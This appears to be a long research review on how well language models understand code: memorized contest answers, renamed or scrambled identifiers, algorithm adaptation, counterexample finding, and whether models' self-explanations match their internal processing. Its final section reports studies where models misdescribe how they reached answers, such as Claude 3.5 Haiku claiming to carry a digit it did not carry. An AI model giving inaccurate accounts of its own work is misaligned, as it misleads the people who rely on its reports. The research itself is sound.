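Models solve old contest problems more often than new ones, which suggests that they remember some of the old ones. In *ELABORATION* (2025), GPT-4o solved 50.6% of problems released before its training cutoff and 38.7% of later ones. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the figures were 66.7% and 59.3%. GPT-4o's gap was 6 points on easy problems and 19 on medium ones, perhaps because it could solve most easy problems without having seen them. Later problems may also be harder than earlier ones with the same difficulty label, so memory may not explain the whole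 gap.

These scores measure how well models solve problems, but a published solution often comes with an editorial, so a model that has seen the solution may well have seen the explanation too. Researchers still use old problems. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) acknowledges that its problems predate the end of its models' training data, and describes its scores as a mixture of retrieval and reasoning.

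Le, Pham and colleagues tested more directly for memorized answers. They gave models contest programs with new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input, which was in the published dataset. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, where a match could happen by chance. GPT-4o gave the old output in 13 cases with the original names, in 5 when the names were strings of similar-looking characters, and in 2 when the names were misleading. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. In some cases, the original names seem to have helped the model recall an answer. Renaming took away this shortcut, which had inflated the original score, so part of the drop in score isn't a failure to read the renamed program.

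A model can't have memorized the editorial for a problem published after its training, but the problem may still have a familiar solution. Yang and colleagues suggest this is why their most capable models did as well on new LeetCode problems as on old ones. *AlgoSkill* (2026) generates its problems procedurally, which makes direct memorization unlikely, but these problems can also call for standard methods.

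### Good names for scrambled code

In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) tested how much a model's account of a program depends on the code it is given. Compiling a program into machine code usually removes its names. A decompiler can rebuild something like the source, but it has to invent names such as `param_1` and `local_c`. Asjad asked Claude Sonnet 5 to add descriptive names and comments to these rebuilt functions, then measured how close the new names were in meaning to the originals.

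Of the 45 functions, 25 were textbook exercises. Asjad wrote the other 20 after finalizing the study plan and kept them unpublished, so no released model could have memorized them. Claude's names for these new functions scored 0.309. The same names scored 0.237 when compared with the wrong functions, which gives the chance level, and synonyms chosen by a person scored 0.435. Claude's score was about a third of the way from chance to the synonym score, so its names did recover some information about the functions.

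Asjad then scrambled the input by replacing each occurrence of a name with an independently chosen random name from the same function. A loop might initialize one variable, test another and increment a third, so the code no longer made sense. Claude's naming score on the new functions changed by about 0.001. Gemini 3.6 Flash, given the same inputs, also showed no detectable change. A model judge rated the output highly readable whether or not the input had been scrambled.

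The models may have supplied the names such functions usually have, without following the variables through the code. This is the more obvious interpretation, and it would mean they relied on familiarity with similar functions, since nobody had published these ones. They may instead have inferred the names from the operations, all of which scrambling left in place. A loop that runs until the end of a piece of text is still recognizable, and a model could reasonably call a variable `count` because it goes up by one. Asjad acknowledges that the study can't rule out this second explanation, and that doing so would take a test that changes the operations and keeps the names.

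The finding of no change is also imprecise. Asjad claims only to rule out effects larger than 0.056, because the estimates moved noticeably when the experiment was repeated. Claude's whole advantage over chance on the new functions was 0.072, so a large part of it could still have depended on the scrambled information. Both models also ran without extended reasoning. It is more certain that a reader of the polished output couldn't have told that the input was nonsense.

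### What a drop after renaming shows

Programmers also rely on names, so doing worse without them doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. Most functions called `sort` do sort, so the name is good evidence of what the code does. Research that Shen and colleagues review found that descriptive names help programmers find some defects faster, and that misleading landmarks in code give them false first impressions. Names can also convey information that isn't in the code. Grid updates alone may not reveal that the game is Minesweeper, so a model that can't identify the game once the names are removed has lost information but may still understand every step of the program.

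*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 computer science undergraduates who had predicted the outputs of the same short functions. The students got 40.5% right with the original names, 38.7% with meaningless ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. Beginners fell from 34.2% to about 26% with either kind of renaming, while the most experienced group rose from 40.5% to 55.6% with misleading names. The researchers conclude that experts depend less on names. But some of that rise is probably chance, because false names are unlikely to make a program easier and the most experienced of 50 students can't have given many answers.

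A small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The table from Shen and colleagues shows the same pattern. The model didn't need the names, so a lack of information can't explain its 12-point drop when they were misleading. The students as a whole fell by 2.5 points with misleading names.

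The evidence that a model follows names over code would therefore be strongest if the code settles the answer, and placeholder names reduce accuracy only a little while false names reduce it a lot. The wrong answers would also match what the false names suggest, and the model wouldn't mention the conflict or do better when warned. The drop in accuracy from false names should be clearly larger than people's on the same programs, and larger than chance would produce. A score of 90% on 100 programs has a standard error of 3 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points on a set of that size is very weak evidence.

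Changing a program's names may also lower accuracy for reasons other than the model trusting those names. When Le, Pham and colleagues asked four models to predict the outputs of contest programs, look-alike names, such as long strings of similar characters, lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 23.8 points, while misleading names lowered it by only 0.6 to 5.5. If the models had trusted the names, the misleading ones should have lowered accuracy most. The models more likely lost track of which variable was which, as a person would.

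A model can also keep a false name in code that it describes correctly. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a physics simulation in which a force that pushes objects apart was named `attraction`. In readable code, Claude corrected such names. When the code had been deliberately obscured, Claude kept the false names in its cleaned-up version, but in 15 of 17 runs it wrote comments that described the real operation. The one person who scored the comments knew which names were false, so the exact count is uncertain. Still, an examiner who checked only the names would have concluded that Claude had misread the program.

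### Newer reasoning models

Models that reason at length handle these changes much better than earlier models, at least on short programs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the newest reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, predicted the outputs of changed list functions almost perfectly and hardly ever answered as if the functions were unchanged. Familiarity still affected them somewhat. When they were shown both versions of a common function and asked which they could reason about more confidently, they preferred the original, though nobody had told them that one version was altered.

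GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-4 in the study by Khatib and colleagues suggests the same thing. In nearly half of the cases where its explanations revealed the change, GPT-5.2 also called it a bug or an error. Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may be noticing departures from a standard pattern instead of reasoning deeply about the code. But a model has to read the changed line to notice that it departs from the pattern. In the changed Sign Swap program, knowing the usual solution would help a careful reader see that "at most h" is wrong. GPT-5.2 still missed 22 of 150 changes, 12 of which involved deleting, repeating or moving a statement.

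Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They rewrote programs in five ways that don't affect the output, such as renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition and writing out the last steps of a loop separately. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 predicted the original programs' outputs almost perfectly and gave sound reasons, but had some of the largest drops of the nine models after the rewrites. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models lack a stable grasp of what programs mean. They also point out that both models were released after the test programs and may have trained on them. If so, the original scores were too high, and some of the drop comes from losing that advantage. Starting near 100% also left both models more room to fall than a model that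 starts at 40%.

The results may differ partly because the two studies changed the programs in different ways. Yang and colleagues changed one operator or number and kept the program's layout. In the other study, the largest drops came from writing out part of a loop, which makes the code longer and less like what people write.

Reasoning models can also fail where names offer little help. In *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?*, Mousavi (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.6 on diagrams of messages passing between the parts of a system, some with labels as bare as `i1` and `m0`. The models got about 88% of the basic questions right, such as which event comes first, but only about 36% of the tasks that involved combining charts or removing events from them. When they placed two charts side by side, they kept ordering events that could happen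 in any order. In the few harder tasks they got right, they had written and run a Python program to work out the answer.

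## Can a model use the idea that it has explained?

Someone who understands an algorithm can usually do more than explain it. They can trace it on a given input, recognize other problems it solves, adapt it when the problem changes, and find an input on which a faulty version fails. Researchers have tested language models on versions of all four tasks.

Most of these studies didn't also grade the model's explanation of the same algorithm. A low score shows that the model has trouble using the algorithm, but its explanation might have been just as bad. To find a gap between explaining and using, researchers need both results from the same model on the same material. Mancoridis and colleagues had both, but for literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases rather than algorithms.

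### Carrying out an algorithm by hand

*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more than 3,000 problems, each meant to require one of 27 algorithms and written by experienced contestants. The prompt names the algorithm and forbids running code, so the model has to work out the answer in text.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, one of the best models tested, scored 92% on bit operations, recursion and simple searches. It scored 69% on a group that includes greedy methods and 49% on a group that is mostly dynamic programming. Dynamic programming solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it and building on them, so one wrong entry can make all the later ones wrong.

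You can't tell from a wrong final number which step failed. In one sample problem, eight students of different heights stand in rows of six, one and one, with the row of six at the front. The model has to count the arrangements in which heights fall from left to right in each row and from back to front in each column. If the rows line up on the left, there is only one. If the row of six were at the back, there would be 21. A model that answered 21 might have carried out the dynamic programming correctly but with the rows in the wrong order.

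Some of the scores are also hard to explain by differences in understanding. On dynamic programming over trees, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 18%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 30%. The small model is unlikely to understand the method better, so something else about these problems probably affected the results.

A model can fail because a trace is long, too. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, it will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Some traces don't even fit in the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 16 disks take 65,535. *AlgBench* had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, too few to list those moves even at one token each. A model that can state the rule for every move would still fail such a test. Letting the model run code removes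 this problem, but then the computer does the tracing, and the test measures whether the model can write the program.

*AlgBench*'s analysis of wrong answers comes closest to showing a model state an idea and then not use it. Models sometimes set up a correct dynamic programming solution, began to carry it out, and then dropped it to look for a better one. The researchers suggest that training has made models tend to avoid the highly predictable text, such as numbers and brackets, that these calculations require. Their evidence is that such text tends to appear near words like "wait", which doesn't show that it causes the change of plan. They analysed only wrong answers and had another model assign the error types, so the study can't show how often a correct plan leads to a wrong result.

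### Recognizing the algorithm but misjudging the code

Two programs can use the same algorithm and still behave differently. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) showed models two human-written programs for the same contest problem, in C++, Java or Python, and asked whether they always give the same output. A pair counted as equivalent if both programs had passed the judge's tests, and as different if one had failed.

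Judging whether two programs are equivalent is harder than tracing one input, because the model has to find an input on which their outputs differ or conclude that none exists. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of nine models, correctly classified 80 to 85% of the equivalent pairs and 83 to 93% of the different ones, depending on the languages. On the easiest problems, it judged 83.0% of the equivalent pairs to be equivalent, but also 5.5% of the different pairs. On the hardest, the figures were 54.2% and 33.3%, so its answers were a much less reliable guide to whether the programs were equivalent.

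The researchers then read o4-mini's reasoning for 72 pairs that it kept getting wrong. In 17 cases, the label was at fault and the model's verdict was defensible. In another 17, the model lacked or misapplied some knowledge, such as that a built-in binary search may return any of several equal elements. In the other 38, it had the relevant knowledge but failed to connect the algorithm to what the code did. In 11 of these, it identified a similar approach in the two programs and did not compare them further, and in 21 it missed a detail of how the code runs.

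One pair of programs looked for prime divisors. Both tested candidate divisors, but only one divided the number by each divisor it found. Suppose a program looks for the prime factors of 14 by trying divisors up to its square root, about 3.7. It finds 2, and if it divides 14 by 2, it is left with 7, the other prime factor. If it skips the division, it never finds the 7. The model correctly described what both programs were meant to do, but it overlooked the missing division and called them equivalent.

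In these cases, the model seems to explain an idea but fail to use it. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose cases where the verdict was wrong and did not grade the reasoning behind correct verdicts. The answer format also put the verdict before the explanation, so some explanations may justify a verdict the model had already reached. Many of the errors were specific to o4-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the label on 36 of the 72 pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 31, though agreeing was a mistake wherever the label was wrong.

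### Recognizing the same algorithm in another problem

*AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) tests whether models can identify when two problems with different stories need the same algorithm. Each of its 402 questions has a reference problem and four options. The correct option has exactly the same expert-assigned algorithm labels as the reference problem but very different wording. The other three are worded similarly to the reference problem but share none of its labels.

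In one question, the reference problem is about friends who live along a line and may each move by one house. A tempting wrong option is about friends standing along a straight road, and the correct option is about cats playing a game with coloured ribbons. A standard keyword search gets only 12.7% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, because the wrong options tend to share more words with the reference problem.

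The models answered under five conditions:

| What the model compared | o3-mini | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | 65.9% | 45.1% |
| Its own summaries of the problems | 63.4% | 44.2% |
| Its own solution attempts in words | 74.4% | 54.8% |
| Its own solution attempts in code | 75.1% | 53.4% |
| Correct human solutions | 72.6% | 59.7% |

Writing attempted solutions in words helped o3-mini answer about 34 more questions correctly, while writing summaries led it to answer about 10 fewer. The summaries were supposed to remove the story and keep the underlying problem. They lowered the scores of seven models and raised those of the other five by less than a point, which suggests that the stories weren't the main difficulty. Unlike the statements and summaries, the attempts include a proposed method. The models probably did badly with the statements because they compared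 the problems without first working out how to solve each one.

That would make it a case of unused ability, like some of the theory-of-mind failures that Saxena and colleagues found. The models could produce the method, or something close to it, but didn't until someone asked. More reasoning is not the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B scored 47.5% when it reasoned at length about the statements and 51.4% when it compared attempts in words without the long reasoning. The comparison also took about a quarter as much text.

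Comparing the attempts helped even though most were wrong. Only 16.0% of Qwen3-4B's programs solved their problems, but comparing them raised its score from 43.3% to 53.9%. Li and Mooney reasonably conclude that a wrong attempt can still contain the right strategy, since a program can use the right algorithm and fail on a detail. But the model may also have made the same mistake on both problems, in which case the two attempts would match even though neither contained the right idea.

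Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.5% with human solutions but only 53.0% with its own programs. It could often recognize a shared algorithm in human solutions, but it seems to have missed the algorithm when it attempted the problems itself. o3-mini's scores with its own attempts in words and with human solutions differed by about seven questions, which could easily be chance.

The labels are also broad, which limits what a correct answer shows. In the question about the friends and the cats, the shared labels are "greedy stays ahead" and "structural arguments". These cover many methods and ways of proving them correct, so two problems can have both labels without sharing a key idea. A model could therefore match the problems without being able to solve either.

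A solution attempt written in words is a kind of explanation. But nobody graded these attempts, so we can't tell how often a model described a method correctly and then failed to recognize it in another problem.

### Adapting when the old method stops working

In *ALGOBENCH*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) changed contest problems so that their known solutions no longer work. They checked each new reference solution against a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 small inputs.

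In one original problem, the program must find the sums of many stretches of a fixed list. The standard solution stores running totals, so each sum takes one subtraction. For [3, 1, 4], the totals are 0, 3, 4 and 8, and the sum of 1 and 4 is 8 − 3 = 5. In the changed problem, some operations add a number to every element in a stretch, and others find a stretch's largest element instead of its sum. Subtracting totals can't find a maximum, so the new solution uses a segment tree, which stores results for stretches of different lengths.

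Another original problem asks for as many non-overlapping time slots as possible, and always taking the slot that ends first solves it. The changed version gives each slot a type and limits how often the type may switch. Suppose the slots run from 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6, with types A, B and A, and no switches are allowed. The old method takes all three slots, but the correct answer is two.

GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems on its first attempt and 55.8% of the changed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. The results for five older models are much less reliable, because the researchers fully verified them on only 11 problems and the paper's tables give different figures. GPT-4o scores 50.0% on the changed problems in one table and 72.7% in another, which shows no drop.

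A lower score may just mean that the new problems are harder. Song and colleagues therefore also report a trap rate, the share of failed programs that reuse the old algorithm. It was 19.2% for GPT-5.4 and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, so most of their failures had some other cause. Of 400 failed GPT-4o programs that the researchers classified by hand, 42.3% used the old method, 21.8% used a method that was too slow and 9.0% had ordinary coding bugs.

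The trap rate is easy to misread because it is a share of failed programs, not of all programs. When the prompt also included the original problem, GPT-5.4's trap rate rose from 19.2% to 27.5%. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the example can lead a model to stick with the old algorithm. But GPT-5.4 also solved more of the changed problems (70.7%, up from 55.8%), so it had fewer failures, and the share of all its programs that reused the old algorithm stayed at about 8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share rose from about 2% to 11%, but on very few problems.

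The trap rate is still more useful than the share of problems solved for judging whether a model understood the old algorithm. Someone can understand running totals perfectly without having heard of segment trees, but they should notice that running totals can't find a maximum. A model that uses running totals anyway has missed the method's limits, but it may have understood them well if it tries something else and fails.

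Song and colleagues came close to testing explanation when they had GPT-4o-mini identify how the required method had changed before it wrote any code. Its score rose from 44.3% to 67.2%, and its trap rate fell from 18.2% to 11.8%. A general instruction to reason first raised the score further, to 81.8%, but left the trap rate unchanged. GPT-4o-mini was one of the less reliable models, and nobody graded its descriptions of the change. So the study shows that models have trouble adapting algorithms, but it doesn't show whether they could explain the originals.

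On one changed problem, all the sampled programs passed the tests with a wrong method. The task was to choose the items with the highest total value that fit in a bag with a weight limit, and the programs took the items with the highest value per kilogram first. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg and the items weigh 6, 5 and 5 kg and are worth 12, 9 and 9. The programs would take the 6 kg item, worth 12, and have no room for another, but the two 5 kg items would fit and are worth 18 together.

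### Finding an input that breaks a program

Codeforces contestants look for counterexamples like this when they "hack" someone else's program: they read it and submit an input that makes it fail. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) turns this into a test for models. The model gets a problem and one faulty program and has to write a single input that makes the program fail. Its score is the share of faulty programs for which it succeeds.

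*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts an input only if it obeys the problem's rules, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails on it. On Sign Swap, for example, [0, −1] makes the standard program print the wrong answer, but it doesn't count because the problem doesn't allow zeros.

The target programs had passed an earlier, weaker set of tests and failed the official ones, so many of their faults were probably subtle. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them when it reasoned at length and 23.8% when it didn't. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 35.7%, though the two solved similar shares of problems from the same collection (78.4% and 78.6% on the original tests). Skill at solving problems is therefore a fairly poor predictor of skill at finding other people's mistakes. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that human editorials helped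 models solve problems but did not noticeably improve the tests the models wrote.

Shi and colleagues argue that a successful hack reflects an understanding of how the program behaves. But a very large input can crash a program even if whoever wrote the input doesn't know where the fault is, and their system lets the model run the target program, generate very large or unusual inputs, and revise an input after it fails. When they removed the component that analyses the program for weaknesses, GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell only from 51.4% to 49.9%. Removing the chance to revise lowered it to 46.6%.

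Nobody graded the models' explanations of the faults, so these results don't show whether a model that can explain a fault can also exploit it. A stricter test would have the model identify the faulty step and predict both the correct output and the program's wrong one before running anything. The strongest models of late 2026 are also much better than the ones in this study, so their success rates would probably be higher.

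### Grading explanation and use together

To find out whether a model can use an idea that it has explained, an examiner needs to test both on the same problems. For Sign Swap, the questions might be:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Why can the program put all the minus signs first? | Swaps can move the signs anywhere but never change the sizes or the number of negatives, and a sorted list has its negatives first |
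| Trace | What list does the program build from [4, −1, −6, 5], and what does it print? | [−4, −1, 6, 5] and "no" |
| Recognize | Which of these other problems depends on a pattern that the moves can't change? | Parity Sort, where odd numbers stay in the positions that held odd numbers |
| Adapt | A move now flips the signs of any two numbers. Can the moves sort [1, −2, 3, −4]? | Yes, by flipping −2 and −4 |
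| Refute | This program puts a minus sign on the first h + 1 numbers. On which legal list does it fail? | [−1, 2, 3] |

The adapting question detects a model that has only memorized the original argument. The number of negatives can now change, so the old reason for answering "no" to this list no longer applies. But the number still stays odd or stays even.

Sign Swap is too well known for a real test, so the examiner should use new problems. The model should do each task in a fresh session, because an earlier explanation in the prompt could help or mislead it. An expert who hasn't seen how the model did on the other tasks should grade the explanation against a statement of the key idea written in advance.

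The examiner then counts how often the model failed to use the idea in problems that it explained correctly. Some of these failures will be unrelated to the idea, so each task needs a control. For tracing, the control could be a meaningless program with the same number of steps. For recognizing, the examiner could supply correct solutions, as Li and Mooney did. For adapting, the examiner could state the new idea and ask only for the program. For refuting, the examiner could describe the fault and ask only for the input.

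Suppose, with invented figures, that a model explains 160 of 200 solutions correctly but fails on the changed version of 56 of those 160 problems. When the examiner gives it the new idea, it still fails on 24 of them, possibly because of coding mistakes. If the hint never causes a new failure, that leaves 32 problems on which the model explained the original solution and could write the new program, but didn't work out how to change the idea without the hint. The examiner could retry these 32 without the hint but with the model's own explanation in the prompt, to test whether the model had the idea but didn't use it.

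Chance can also produce an apparent gap between explaining an algorithm and using it. When Sun, Uchôa and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs of programs, its verdict changed between runs on 18% of them. Suppose a model gets 80% of explanations and 80% of traces right, and the mistakes are unrelated. It will then give a correct explanation but a wrong trace on 16% of problems (0.8 × 0.2). The examiner should therefore repeat each task several times and look for problems where the model consistently explains the algorithm well but fails to use it correctly. Human contestants should answer the same questions, since some of Pelchen's students also made this kind of mistake.

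The examiner also needs to test the model on changed versions of the problems it explained wrongly. In the invented example, the model failed on 35% of the changed problems after explaining the original solutions correctly. If it also failed on 14 of the 40 (35%) whose original solutions it explained wrongly, a correct explanation would not help the examiner predict whether the model could adapt the idea.

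## Does a model's account of its own solution match how it reached it?

When someone asks a model how it solved a problem, it can describe the solution correctly but misreport how it reached it. For example, it might recall the Sign Swap program from memory but claim to have worked it out from the key idea. A reader can check the description of the program against the problem and the code. Checking the model's account of how it reached the program requires evidence about what happened inside the model, which is much harder to get.

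### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest example comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Inside the model, the researchers found two processes running side by side. One estimated the size of the sum, treating the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and getting around 92. The other worked with the last digits and used the fact that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

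This is a sound way to add. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the closest number with the right last digit must be the sum. But the process doesn't carry a 1, so the model's account was wrong about the tens. The account was roughly right about the last digit, because the model had memorized the sums of single digits, as many people do.

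Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to produce correct answers. Nothing in that adjustment required its method of adding to match the explanations.

### How the researchers looked inside

The units of a language model are hard to interpret, partly because a unit often seems to have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal processing using 30 million "features", few of which are active at a time. A person can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Labeling was unusually easy for addition, because the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from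 0 to 99. They then traced how the active features influenced one another and the final answer, and drew these influences in a diagram called an attribution graph.

The graph describes the imitation, not the original model, so the team tested it by changing activity inside the original. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

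They also found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active when the model had to supply the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the last-digit process, but weaker evidence that the diagram is complete. The imitation fails to reproduce some of the model's activity, and the method doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. In the conversation where Claude described carrying, they found the same features behind the answer, so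 Claude probably hadn't switched methods there. But they report this conversation for only one sum, so we can't tell from it how often models misdescribe their own work.

Researchers also disagree about how language models add in general. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions, which seems closer to the school method. It also reviews evidence for a "bag of heuristics", in which many small rules each favour certain answers, and for a method that treats numbers as rotations.

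### Predicting answers to changed questions

Tracing a model's internal processing is slow and often fails, so many researchers test how useful its explanations are to readers. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed versions of the question. If a model predicts heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was misleading.

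Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They collected answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and two kinds of explanation: reasoning written before the answer and a justification written afterwards. They then changed each question in seven ways, for instance by replacing "car" with "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Predictors first saw the original question and the model's answer, and later also saw the explanation.

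| Predictor | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model judge | Reasoning before the answer | +30.2 points |
| Weaker model judge | Justification afterwards | +31.5 points |
| Stronger model judge | Reasoning before the answer | +14.9 points |
| Stronger model judge | Justification afterwards | +15.6 points |
| 28 people | Both kinds, GPT-4 only | +2.0 points |

The large gains for the model judges probably overstate how much they learned. A judge could decline to predict an answer if it had too little information. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may come from judges declining less often.

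The human participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant first predicted the model's answer correctly, but then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations faithfully described the models' internal processes.

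A larger study gives a more favourable picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person, such as a patient or an employee, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction. The two versions of a question differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted the answers with and without the explanation, and the researchers computed

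gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the share of correct predictions. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, so the gain is 0.3. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. For 5 to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

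A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This is plausible, but the model may not need to observe its own processing to explain itself this well. A habit of giving age a lot of weight, for example, could shape its answer, its explanation and its next answer.

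Simulatability also can't distinguish two methods that give the same results. A reader who believes that Claude carried the 1 and a reader who knows about the two processes will both predict correct sums. The methods might differ only in the mistakes they produce. Forgetting to carry would spoil 36 + 59 but not 31 + 42, which has nothing to carry, while a bad estimate could spoil either sum. A fair test of a self-explanation therefore needs questions on which the stated method and its alternatives would give different answers.

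Programs raise another difficulty, because a reader can't predict the exact text a model will write. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) discusses this problem for news summaries. With programs, an examiner could ask the reader to predict something narrower, such as which algorithm the model will use if the input limit rises from a thousand to a million.

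### Training models to describe their own computations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to be real introspection, because a model generates them the same way it generates answers, without access to information about that process. Even if that is right, training might help, because researchers who have measured something inside a model can train it to report what they found.

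In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of question about a model's own computations. The model had to describe what kind of text activates one of its internal features, predict how its output would change if someone altered its internal activity, and predict whether its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. For instance, if the prompt contained a hint, the model had to say whether it would still choose the same answer without it. The researchers took the correct answers from existing interpretability methods or from running the experiment.

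The first task was to explain the features of Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for how closely its descriptions matched the reference descriptions. An untrained copy scored 40.1, even counting only the best of its five attempts. Reusing the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so the trained model was doing more than looking up its nearest example.

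The researchers conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations, because the trained copy also outperformed Qwen3-8B (70.3) and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (63.9). But two close relatives of the target scored 77.0 and 77.1, so the advantage doesn't require being the same model. Much of it may come from representing information similarly. The larger Llama's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers taught it to translate the target's internal activity into its own format. It remained well behind on a harder test with a different kind of internal activity. The copy's parameters also differed from those of the model it explained, because only the copy had been trained to give explanations.

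*Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report how they weigh considerations in a choice. The models chose on behalf of characters, for example picking which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and the researchers estimated the weights from those choices. For characters outside the training examples, training raised the correlation between the reported and estimated weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These weights summarize behaviour, so a correct report of them need not describe the steps the model took to choose.

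An accurate self-report also doesn't show that a model has introspected. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its training taught it to. For a report to count as introspection, the internal state it describes must cause it, and the model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output. Researchers can test for this by changing something inside a model and asking the model about it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), they disturbed the model's internal activity at chosen positions and identified components that affected whether and where it reported a disturbance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds sham trials in which nothing changes, so that a model can't score well by always reporting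 a change. Even a model that detects such disturbances may be unable to describe how it solved a programming problem.

Training can also make explanations sound better without making them more useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two Qwen models to explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. The explanations did not help at all before training. Afterwards, they helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained explanations confidently named specific changes that would supposedly alter the model's behaviour, but these were often wrong. This result is much less encouraging than that of Mayne and colleagues, most likely because it is easier to name the relevant details in a short patient profile than to say why an open-ended answer went wrong.

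### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning written before an answer might have caused it, but a justification written afterwards can't have. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, use a small algorithm to show that this difference can matter. They trained five open models to multiply each of eight numbers by a fixed weight, add up the results and answer 1 if the total was positive and 0 otherwise. A model could be asked for either the answer alone or an explanation with every step of the calculation, and it generated each without the other in its context.

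The models' explanations ended with the correct answer at least 99% of the time. When the models answered directly, they were right only 47 to 64% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. So they could carry out the algorithm in writing but evidently didn't when they answered directly. Anyone who took the explanation as an account of how a model reached its direct answer would have been misled.

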